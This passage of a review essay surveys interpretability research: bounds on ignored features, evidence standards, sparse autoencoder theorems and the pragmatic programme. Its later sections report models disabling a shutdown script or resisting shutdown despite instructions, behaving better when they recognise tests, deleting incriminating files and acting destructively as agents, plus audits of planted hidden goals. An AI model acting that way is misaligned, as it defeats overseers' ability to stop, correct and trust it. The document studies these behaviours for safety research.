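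### A bound on what the explanation leaves out

An auditor might not need a complete explanation of a model if someone could limit the effect of whatever the explanation omits. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want a guarantee of this form. Suppose a tool splits the model's internal state into a part r that it explains and a part s that it ignores. Let X be a measurable quantity that matters for safety, such as the model's probability of complying with a dangerous request. The guarantee would be that

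|X(r, s) − X(r, s′)| ≤ ε

for any two values s and s′ that the ignored part can take. In words, changes confined to the ignored part cannot move X by more than ε. The auditor then wouldn't have to show that the ignored part contains nothing dangerous, because whatever it contains could barely affect X.

A toy case shows why ordinary measurements don't provide such a bound. Let r and s be single numbers, and let X = r + 0.01s + ReLU(s − 5). If s stays between −2 and 2 on every test input, varying s changes X by at most 0.04, and a researcher might reasonably call s noise. But if an unusual prompt drives s to 9, s adds 4.09 to X. The bound has to cover every value s can take, not only those seen in testing.

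Greenspan and colleagues hope to derive bounds from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while averaging out finer detail. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas, for instance, without following each molecule. They can prove for some systems, and show by experiment for others, that the discarded detail hardly affects the large-scale quantities, a property called separation of scales. A tool based on it would take a set of features, a cutoff between coarse and fine detail, and an allowed error for X. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their influence on X, and a limit on the influence of the rest.

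So far this is a research agenda, and it has no theorem for language models. Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous results in toy models and restricted settings first, and they stress that not every system has separation of scales. They also think a probabilistic bound is a more realistic goal than a strict one. Such a bound would improve on current tools but could still permit the rare catastrophic case that motivates the research. Until proofs exist, they suggest perturbing the ignored directions and checking that X stays within its tolerance. This brings back the original problem, since researchers can try only some perturbations.

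A bound also covers only the X that someone chose. We can measure directly whether a model complies with a given type of request, but we can measure whether it is deceiving its user only by using a probe or a human judge as a proxy, and the guarantee is then only as reliable as that proxy.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers often use words such as "mechanism" and "encodes" without saying what their experiments measured. They sort claims by the evidence each one needs, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

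| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable at this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
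| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder (association, intervention, counterfactuals) doesn't settle a question on a higher rung. For example, activations might predict refusal only because an earlier layer detects violent language and separately influences both. Changing the activations would then not affect refusal.

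The counterfactual rung fits neural networks less well than it fits medicine. Nobody can give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, so a claim about what would have happened needs a model of everything that stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching lacks such a model. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, with the same random seed, and change a single activation, which directly answers a counterfactual question about activations. The difficulty remains when the question is about a concept, such as what the model would have done had it "been honest", because someone must decide which activations change with honesty and which stay the same.

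For safety, the last column of the table matters more than the choice of rung. Even a perfect counterfactual covers only one prompt, so climbing the ladder doesn't by itself turn a claim of control into one of reliability or absence. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate issue, asking whether the evidence supports only one explanation and under what conditions a causal result transfers to new data. They would ask the same questions of anyone who judges tools by their success on practical tasks.

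Shi and colleagues prefer six levels to three. At the lowest level, some decoder can extract information about a feature. The next four levels are reading the feature's value accurately, recovering its direction, replacing the activation without changing the model's behaviour, and changing behaviour through the pathway that the explanation claims. At the highest level, the explanation predicts the results of interventions not used to construct it. The scale separates some successes that are easy to confuse. For instance, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour while producing it by a different computation.

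A component can also pass several tests that still don't justify the label researchers give it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines claims about the roles of attention heads, using simple computation prompts and a small controlled model. It concludes that a head may matter for a behaviour, carry decodable information and have an effect that researchers can remove and restore, but that this evidence doesn't justify a claim about what the head means. Such a claim requires interventions that match the proposed role.

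### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues checked for this problem in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers from 2021 to 2026. They rated both the rung that each claim's method reaches and the rung that its wording implies. A linear probe counts as association and ablation as intervention, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" imply the counterfactual rung. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% had wording that could imply more than the method shows (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung in most of these, but two rungs in 12.4% of all claims, as when a paper trains a probe and reports that the model "encodes" a concept.

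Language models did most of the rating. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human supervision, following a codebook and five worked examples. Seven models, including a second run of Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims independently. Their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The score for wording fell below the 0.6 threshold set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, and was 42% for Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt. "About half" is therefore a rough figure that depends considerably on which model does the rating.

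The share also depends on how literally one reads scientific prose. The researchers put hedged claims such as "may encode" on the same rung as unhedged ones, and they counted "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper later mentioned alternatives. When they reclassified 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. They also use "encodes" inconsistently, treating it as a counterfactual claim in the codebook but listing "X encodes Y" as an association in their checklist for other researchers.

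The choice of papers also limits the result, because the team did not draw a formal random sample and has not published the list. Joshi and colleagues call the survey a pilot and warn against citing it as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. A claim can go beyond what its method shows and still be right. One of their five worked examples came from a paper that described itself as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm. Its method could not show that much, but several groups have since replicated its findings.

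## What learning theory has established so far

A theory could support the assumptions behind interpretability in three ways, and each would entitle an auditor to a different conclusion.

A derivation shows from the data, architecture and training process that the trained network will store sparse features as directions. Researchers could then assume the same of a model nobody has examined, as long as its training met the derivation's conditions.

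A recovery theorem shows that if activations are sums of a few directions, a particular method, such as an SAE, will find those directions. An auditor who trusted that assumption could read the method's dictionary as a list of the model's features. Many recovery theorems are also identifiability theorems, which show that only one explanation fits the evidence, apart from differences that don't matter, such as the order of the latents.

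A solvable toy model is a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It can show that a phenomenon is possible and which quantities control it, but not that it occurs in a language model. The small networks in which Elhage and colleagues observed superposition are almost simple enough to analyse this way. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) simplifies them further by dropping the bias and replacing ReLU with an odd power function, so the average loss can be written as a formula.

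Toy models and recovery theorems are fairly common by now. Derivations are scarcer, and the ones that exist cover simplified models.

### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit call for derivations. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics" because it would describe how training moves a network's parameters, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. Researchers know the architecture, the training objective and the update rule exactly, and they can record every parameter at every step. A theory is hard to develop because these ingredients interact in complicated ways and nobody has a good description of the structure in natural data.

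Simon and colleagues want the theory to make four assumptions of interpretability precise. Two are linear representability and sparsity, which they apply to circuits as well as features. The other two are locality, the assumption that features and circuits are located in particular components of the model, and compositionality, the assumption that complex computations consist of simpler, modular ones.

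Locality and compositionality matter most for work on circuits. For example, a researcher who ablates one component at a time may miss a mechanism that is spread thinly over the whole network.

The paper asks when the four hold or fail, and whether they follow from the training process and the statistics of the data, but it doesn't derive any of them. One of its ten open questions is how to define a feature. Another is whether deep learning minimises some measure of a function's complexity and, if so, whether sparse features and circuits emerge as the solution.

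Even a mature learning mechanics wouldn't replace interpretability. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, since nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixel values. Theorists might therefore prove that a model stores its features as directions without identifying which direction represents deception.

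The theory they want would also be of limited use for safety, because they aim to predict average behaviour accurately, not to give worst-case bounds. They expect the theory to fail in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Such a theory could justify expecting features to be linear in most cases. But showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism requires ruling out exceptions, and a backdoor that someone deliberately trained into a model could well be one of the special cases where the theory fails.

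The practical applications are still weak, too. The strongest one concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Normally the best learning rate changes as a model gets wider, but under a scaling rule called μP it stays nearly constant, so developers can tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The rule is useful, but engineers could have found it by experiment or from a much simpler toy model. Most other results explain patterns that people had already observed. Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. They argue more convincingly that some theory will emerge than that it will help anyone audit a language model.

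### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a second programme with the same aim. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. It treats learning as Bayesian updating, which starts with a spread of possible parameters and shifts probability towards those that fit the data. After n examples, most of the probability lies in the region of parameter space with the lowest value of

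nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region and λ measures the region's effective complexity. The value of λ is small when a large volume of nearby settings does almost as well as the best one.

Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 5, while a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 20. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 145 and 238, so the simple solution wins. Past roughly 14,000 examples, the complicated solution wins because its lower loss outweighs its greater complexity. Researchers in developmental interpretability, a field that grew out of this theory, study training as a series of such transitions, hoping to learn how a network's internal structure forms.

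Simon and colleagues see this community as seeking the same foundation for interpretability with different tools. But the theory has two gaps as support for linearity and sparsity. First, it describes Bayesian updating, while developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Second, its formula doesn't involve directions in activation space. The theory could help explain why a new mechanism appears at a certain point in training even if that mechanism used neither linear nor sparse features.

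### Linear concepts from next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) come closest to deriving linearity, in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume a simple model of text in which hidden concepts determine the next token. They conclude that the usual training objective, together with gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well, promotes linear representations of those concepts. Linear representations emerged in experiments on data that matched the assumptions, and some of the theory's predictions held in the language model LLaMA-2. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, works out which solution gradient descent selects when the vectors representing the contexts are fixed and training adjusts only a linear map from them to the next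 token. If "Paris" follows a context twice as often as "Lyon", the difference between their logits becomes log 2, about 0.69. Because the context vectors are fixed, this result can't explain how a network comes to represent concepts. The paper doesn't derive sparse features either, because it uses "sparse" to refer to the few tokens that can follow a given context. Whether gradient descent produces sparse features is still open, as Simon and colleagues' question about complexity implies.

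### When the best SAE finds the true features

Recovery theorems assume linear features without explaining where they come from. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that every activation is a weighted sum of feature directions and that each feature is active independently with the same small probability. Their SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding.

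They first consider features that share dimensions by forming opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. An SAE that uses the true directions then achieves the lowest possible loss, but it can still get the features' values wrong. In one of their examples, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), because 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. The SAE assigns the features the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

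The values (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation, so no decoder could distinguish them from that activation alone, and neither could the model's own later layers. It is debatable whether the SAE has failed to find something in the model or the model has lost it.

Cui and colleagues then give conditions under which the optimal SAE does recover the true features:

1. The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features.
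2. No two feature directions have a positive dot product.
3. The features are extremely sparse, in the limit where the chance that any given feature is active goes to zero.

In this limit, almost every input that activates any feature activates only one. ReLU then removes all the interference, as it did for the triangle when only one feature was active. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as features, this solution is also the only optimal one, apart from the order of the latents.

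The second condition sharply limits how many features the theorem can cover. In d dimensions, there can be at most 2d nonzero vectors if no two of them have a positive dot product. The theorem can therefore cover at most 8,192 features in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, while researchers train SAEs with millions of latents because they expect superposition to allow far more.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong features

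Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend the analysis to a family of methods that includes SAEs, transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and crosscoders, which read several layers or other sources at once. Their analysis again assumes that activations are sums of sparse, non-negative features.

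1. They replace the true loss with a simpler one that considers each feature on its own. With n features, each active with probability at most q, they require q ≤ 1/n, so that on average no more than one feature is active at a time. The two losses then differ by at most n²q²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input.
2. They divide the possible encoders into regions, according to which features activate which latents. Within a region, the simplified loss is bowl-shaped in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and in the encoder when the decoder is fixed.
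3. They show that a dictionary of the true directions makes the simplified loss small if the directions barely overlap. But other dictionaries can reach exactly zero, including some that contain none of the true features.
4. They show that training can also meet many "partial minima", where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't help. At some of these, one latent responds to several features.

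The bound in the first step is useful only when q is far below 1/n. At q = 1/n it equals C, which is already the most the two losses can differ.

The third step matters most to an auditor, and a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose that a model stores "Spanish" along (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0, 1), with values s and t. An SAE could learn three latents:

| Latent | Activity | Direction |
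|---|---|---|
| Spanish or legal | s + t | (0.5, 0.5) |
| More Spanish than legal | ReLU(s − t) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| More legal than Spanish | ReLU(t − s) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Multiplying each activity by its direction and adding the results always returns (s, t), so the reconstruction is perfect. Yet no latent points along either of the model's two features. A sparsity penalty would favor the true features, because this dictionary needs two latents for a text that is only Spanish. But the training objective of an SAE that keeps the two most active latents does not favor them.

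The fourth step offers an explanation for feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stops responding to a special case of that concept. A "dog" latent might respond to every breed except border collies, which have their own latent. Tang and colleagues prove that hierarchies of concepts make such patterns possible. They don't prove that gradient descent produces these patterns, or that it reaches the best solution.

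### The Linear Representation Bench

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench, a set of artificial activations with known features, to test how often real methods find the right ones. It has 1,000 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with dot products of at most 0.1 between them. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. They trained dictionaries of 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a similarity to it above 0.95.

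| Method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| SAE with ReLU | 0% |
| SAE with JumpReLU (a ReLU with a threshold) | 0% |
| SAE keeping the k most active latents | 84.9% |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% |
| Transcoder | 23.6% |

Every feature in the benchmark is a direction, and there are only 1.3 features per dimension, so this should be an easy case. The best of these methods still missed about 15% of the features. The score depends on the strict threshold, and a latent with a similarity of 0.9 might be good enough for many purposes. But the threshold doesn't explain why the two SAEs scored zero, because their best matches had average similarities of only 0.21 and 0.24.

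Tang and colleagues also tried "feature anchoring", which ties some latents to directions the researchers already know. For the SAE that keeps the k most active latents, this raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. Anchoring is less useful to an auditor looking for a mechanism nobody has thought of.

The benchmark is a separate experiment and doesn't confirm the theorems. It has about ten active features per input, while the first step of the argument allows an average of one. With these numbers, the bound on the difference between the two losses is 100 times the largest possible error.

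### Joining a proof of linearity to a proof of recovery

In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) try to explain both where linear features come from and how to find them. They start from the observation that adding an image model's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball gives roughly its representation of a picture containing both. Their explanation has three steps.

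1. Hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate the data through some complicated function. Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for data of a certain form, a classifier with the lowest possible loss represents these variables linearly.
2. If few enough variables are active at once, compressed sensing can recover them from the activations, even when there are fewer dimensions than variables.
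3. Nobody knows the true variables of a real model, so researchers check the result by testing how easily people can interpret it, on the assumption that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them.

Unlike the other recovery results, this account includes a proof of linearity. But as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the proof requires as many dimensions as variables. This excludes the usual case of superposition, in which there are fewer dimensions than variables. The second step addresses that case but assumes linearity. It also needs most of the variables to be zero, whereas the proof places them on a sphere, where most are normally nonzero.

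The third step also has a problem, because human judgments of similarity depend on context. If asked which of "apple", "orange" and "android" doesn't belong, someone thinking of fruit would pick "android", while someone thinking of operating systems would pick "orange".

### Do trained language models meet the conditions?

| Condition | Where it is needed | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|
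| All features are directions | Cui and colleagues, Tang and colleagues | False for some features, such as days of the week |
| At most about one feature is active at a time | Cui and colleagues, Tang and colleagues | Unknown, but researchers usually let SAEs use tens or hundreds of latents per token |
| Features are active independently | Cui and colleagues | Implausible, since related concepts occur together |
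| No two directions have a positive dot product | Cui and colleagues | Unknown, but would limit features to twice the number of dimensions |
| There are as many dimensions as variables | The proof of linearity used by Klindt and colleagues | False if the model has more features than dimensions |

The table shows that these theorems give little reason to believe that SAEs find the right features in language models. SAEs may still find them, because a theorem's conclusion can hold even when its conditions fail.

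In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) study whether two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds agree. Researchers can measure this without knowing the true features, and if the two SAEs disagree, they can't both be right. Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs will nearly agree, apart from the order and sign of the latents, if four conditions hold. The reconstruction error must be low on almost every input. Directions that the SAE uses on the same input, or on any two inputs it is likely to see, must be close to perpendicular. Latents must occur in varied combinations, and their values must also vary enough.

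They then measured agreement between runs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using dictionaries of 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time. Directions from different runs of a standard SAE matched fairly well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But the runs agreed much less about which latents were active on a given input. The overlap was 0.40 (1 means the same latents and 0 means none in common), so two runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents. Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63.

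Another change, an encoder that works in several steps, did well on artificial data but not on Pythia. Combined with the researchers' other changes, it brought the overlap to 0.997 on artificial data built from random directions. On Pythia, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error of all the versions tested, but better reconstruction didn't make the list of features more stable. The overlap was 0.375, slightly worse than with the standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the encoder.

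Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the features are real, either. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches, and two runs could learn the same patches even if the model doesn't use them as separate features.

### Testing linearity by its consequences

Researchers can assume linearity rather than prove it, work out what else should then be true, and check. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), who also proved the bounds on how many features a layer can store, do this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atomic" features, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which features are active and how strongly.

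They first prove that if inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough, the atomic dictionary is the most economical one. No dictionary that describes every activation exactly can use fewer than K entries per input, and a dictionary smaller than the atomic one must use at least 2K entries on some inputs. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree with no sidewalk nearby, which takes both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better across all situations.

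Peng and colleagues stress that this doesn't show atomic features exist, and that such a strong conclusion might even be a reason to doubt the postulate. So they also prove a result about dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. With a suitable number of active latents, these should still find the most common atomic features, and larger dictionaries should find more of them. This leads to three predictions, which they tested on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Both are embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search.

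- Many latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
- SAEs trained on different data should share latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
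- Large SAEs should find both general concepts and their special cases. On three hierarchies, including cities and biological species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

These tests could have failed, because many researchers expected latents to keep splitting into narrower ones as dictionaries grew. The standard for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. That is a loose definition of "the same feature", but it is still much closer than chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

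In some SAEs, a latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered at the largest sizes, as the theory predicted. But the dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, so it may simply have come from making the smaller SAEs too sparse.

The experiments suggest that SAEs find something stable in these embeddings. They don't show that a model computes with it, and they don't cover models that generate text.

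The theory's guarantees are also weakest for rare features, which an auditor most needs to find. It guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with all the features the dictionary has no room for, combined. If the frequency of features falls off with the square of their rank, then, ignoring constants, a dictionary of 131,072 latents is guaranteed to contain only about the 360 most common. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than their bound guarantees, and they expect that a stronger result can be proved. But dictionaries still recover common features first, and a feature that responds only to a sleeper agent's trigger could be among the rarest in the model.

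## The argument that causal tests and successful predictions are enough

Existing theorems cover so little of what happens in a real language model that an auditor might wait a long time for better ones. Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by what it achieves. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but it now picks narrower safety problems and measures its progress by experiments on current models.

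Its case has three premises:

1. People show that they understand a model by predicting what it will do, or by changing it in the way they intended.
2. Partial understanding has already been useful for safety.
3. Measurable tasks expose bad methods faster than theory does.

The team concludes that researchers should choose between methods by comparing how well they do on such tasks. The third premise goes slightly beyond what the team says. The team mainly criticizes internal measures such as reconstruction error, though it also doubts that anyone can find better techniques by reasoning alone.

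This conclusion is about how to do research and doesn't settle which safety claims a successful test supports. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives an example of a "narrow" theory of how interpretability could help, which is the hope that researchers can reverse-engineer a model fully enough to be sure it contains no deception. The pragmatic researchers mostly give up on claims that a model lacks something like deception, and they don't offer another way to support them, so it is fairer to judge their argument on claims about control and reliability.

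### Proxy tasks and simple methods

A project begins with what the team calls a North Star, a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. Nobody can experiment on future models, so researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model and that tracks progress towards the goal. In this example, they might take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test and try to remove the difference. A proxy is good if succeeding at it would make the researchers more confident that they had moved closer to the North Star.

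Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as control. In one project the team supervised, researchers asked what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. The trained model differed from the original mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where it goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the original model could already backtrack but was bad at choosing when. To test this, they let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal, through a steering vector, when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

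The team prefers evidence of this kind to results that refer only to interpretability's own concepts. For example, the team considers a latent whose activating texts look like evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) weaker evidence than a vector, built from prompts about evaluation, that makes a model blackmail people more often.

The team also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took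 priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

That explanation doesn't apply to every model. The research organisation Palisade later found that some Codex coding models occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The team would also judge ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps on tasks. It doesn't want such work to stop, and it would welcome a complicated method from reverse-engineering or singular learning theory that verifiably worked. A theory of representation could therefore be part of this programme, but only if it produced a useful tool.

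### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness

The team's leading example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Researchers gave the model 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented situations that tempt a model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, it took misaligned actions on none of them. But more than 80% of the time it also remarked that the situation looked like a test, so the perfect score might be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

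The researchers tried to suppress whatever represented evaluation awareness inside the model. They collected 14 vectors. Ten were the directions of SAE latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activations between contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers steered against each vector at every token position and reran the tests.

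| Test | Mentioned being tested, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Most of the vectors either left the rate of misaligned actions at 0% or raised it to between 1% and 5%. The roughly 8% that Google DeepMind's team cites is the highest of the 14 results, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situations were real. It is also lower than the unsteered rate for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was about 11%.

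As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen ones. This produced no misaligned actions, which suggests that an arbitrary disturbance of that size isn't enough to cause the effect.

The results have other possible explanations. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some vectors mixed evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave ethically, in which case steering would have weakened both. The financial crimes test is weak evidence against this, because the model rarely mentioned tests there and steering produced no misconduct. A vector that weakened ethical behaviour in general might have produced some. Steering may also have degraded the model's reasoning. In one steered run, it deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, though it usually discusses such decisions when it misbehaves without steering.

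To see how much these representations matter in ordinary runs, the researchers tested whether four of the latents could predict which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents did only slightly better than chance.

Google DeepMind's team gives the experiment too much credit when it describes the episode as interpretability researchers fixing a broken evaluation. The experiment gave evidence that the 0% score depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested, which is valuable to learn before a release. But it didn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use, and Anthropic concluded that developers need more realistic tests.

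The case is also weaker evidence for simple methods than the team suggests. The team says that the best vector came from a single contrastive pair and that SAEs did not beat it despite years of investment. But the comparison was not controlled, because Anthropic scaled the SAE vectors to a common length and left the contrastive vectors at different lengths. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, the "fake or suspicious content" latent was one of at least two vectors that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

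Anthropic has since used similar methods to look for the causes of misbehaviour it had already observed. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card for the later model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a study of the model's destructive actions while working as an agent. Steering with vectors for positive emotions, such as peacefulness, made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for cautious or perfectionist personas. Activations from just before destructive actions in unsteered runs showed the same pattern. This agreement strengthens the case that the directions contribute to reckless behaviour in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that they are the main cause or that suppressing them would prevent the behaviour.

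### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

Nobody knew the right answer in the Sonnet 4.5 study, but researchers can avoid that problem by building a model with a secret they already know. According to Google DeepMind's team, Marks and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it as practice. The team counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs.

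A blinded audit is a good test of understanding, because the auditors can't fit their explanation to an answer they already have. But this one was easier than a real audit would be. The auditors had a dataset that included the documents that had implanted the goal. These were a small fraction of the total but conspicuous, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A model that picked up a goal by accident during ordinary training might leave no such documents to find. We also can't estimate from one planted goal how often auditors would fail to find others.

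*AuditBench* (2026) extends the idea to a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours. An AI agent acts as the investigator and receives one additional tool at a time. Some tools only change how the agent prompts the model or samples its answers, while others, including SAEs, read or alter the model's activations. This lets researchers measure what access to a model's internals adds to an audit.

### How probing tests changed researchers' minds about SAEs

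Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error. The team later concluded that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would make models interpretable.

The team then tested the prediction that a probe built from a few latents would do better than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar inputs. If latents match the concepts that a model uses, such a probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

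Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported the results in 2025. Lewis Smith, the first author, also criticised the strong feature hypothesis. The researchers trained probes to detect harmful intent in 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks not in the training data.

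The ordinary linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a much broader comparison, across 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

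With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked SAE probes on 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. Including them didn't improve the average score when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

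One latent that responded to mentions of living rooms shows how a probe of this kind can fail. It scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 would be chance, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description "mentions of living rooms" was wrong even though it fitted the English data almost perfectly. By contrast, the Golden Gate Bridge latent responded to pictures of the bridge as well as to text about it.

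Practical tests can also mislead if the competing methods are weak. Bricken and colleagues earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's highest value across a whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried such probes on 60 datasets, and the probes beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of them. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a better baseline that also used the whole prompt. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had found a strong baseline.

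These experiments are good evidence for the third premise. Researchers held a plausible belief about SAEs and used a practical test to show it was wrong, without any theory of how networks represent concepts. Nanda's team then moved most of its effort elsewhere. Other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models also influenced that decision.

The tests were much less informative about why SAEs failed. Smith and colleagues suggest several possibilities. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE might not help. The SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts, which better training could fix. Or their latents may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal.

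Both groups came to doubt that even an ideal SAE would have much advantage over a linear probe. If they are right, the experiments show that SAEs are a poor choice for this job but provide little evidence about whether their latents match the model's features.

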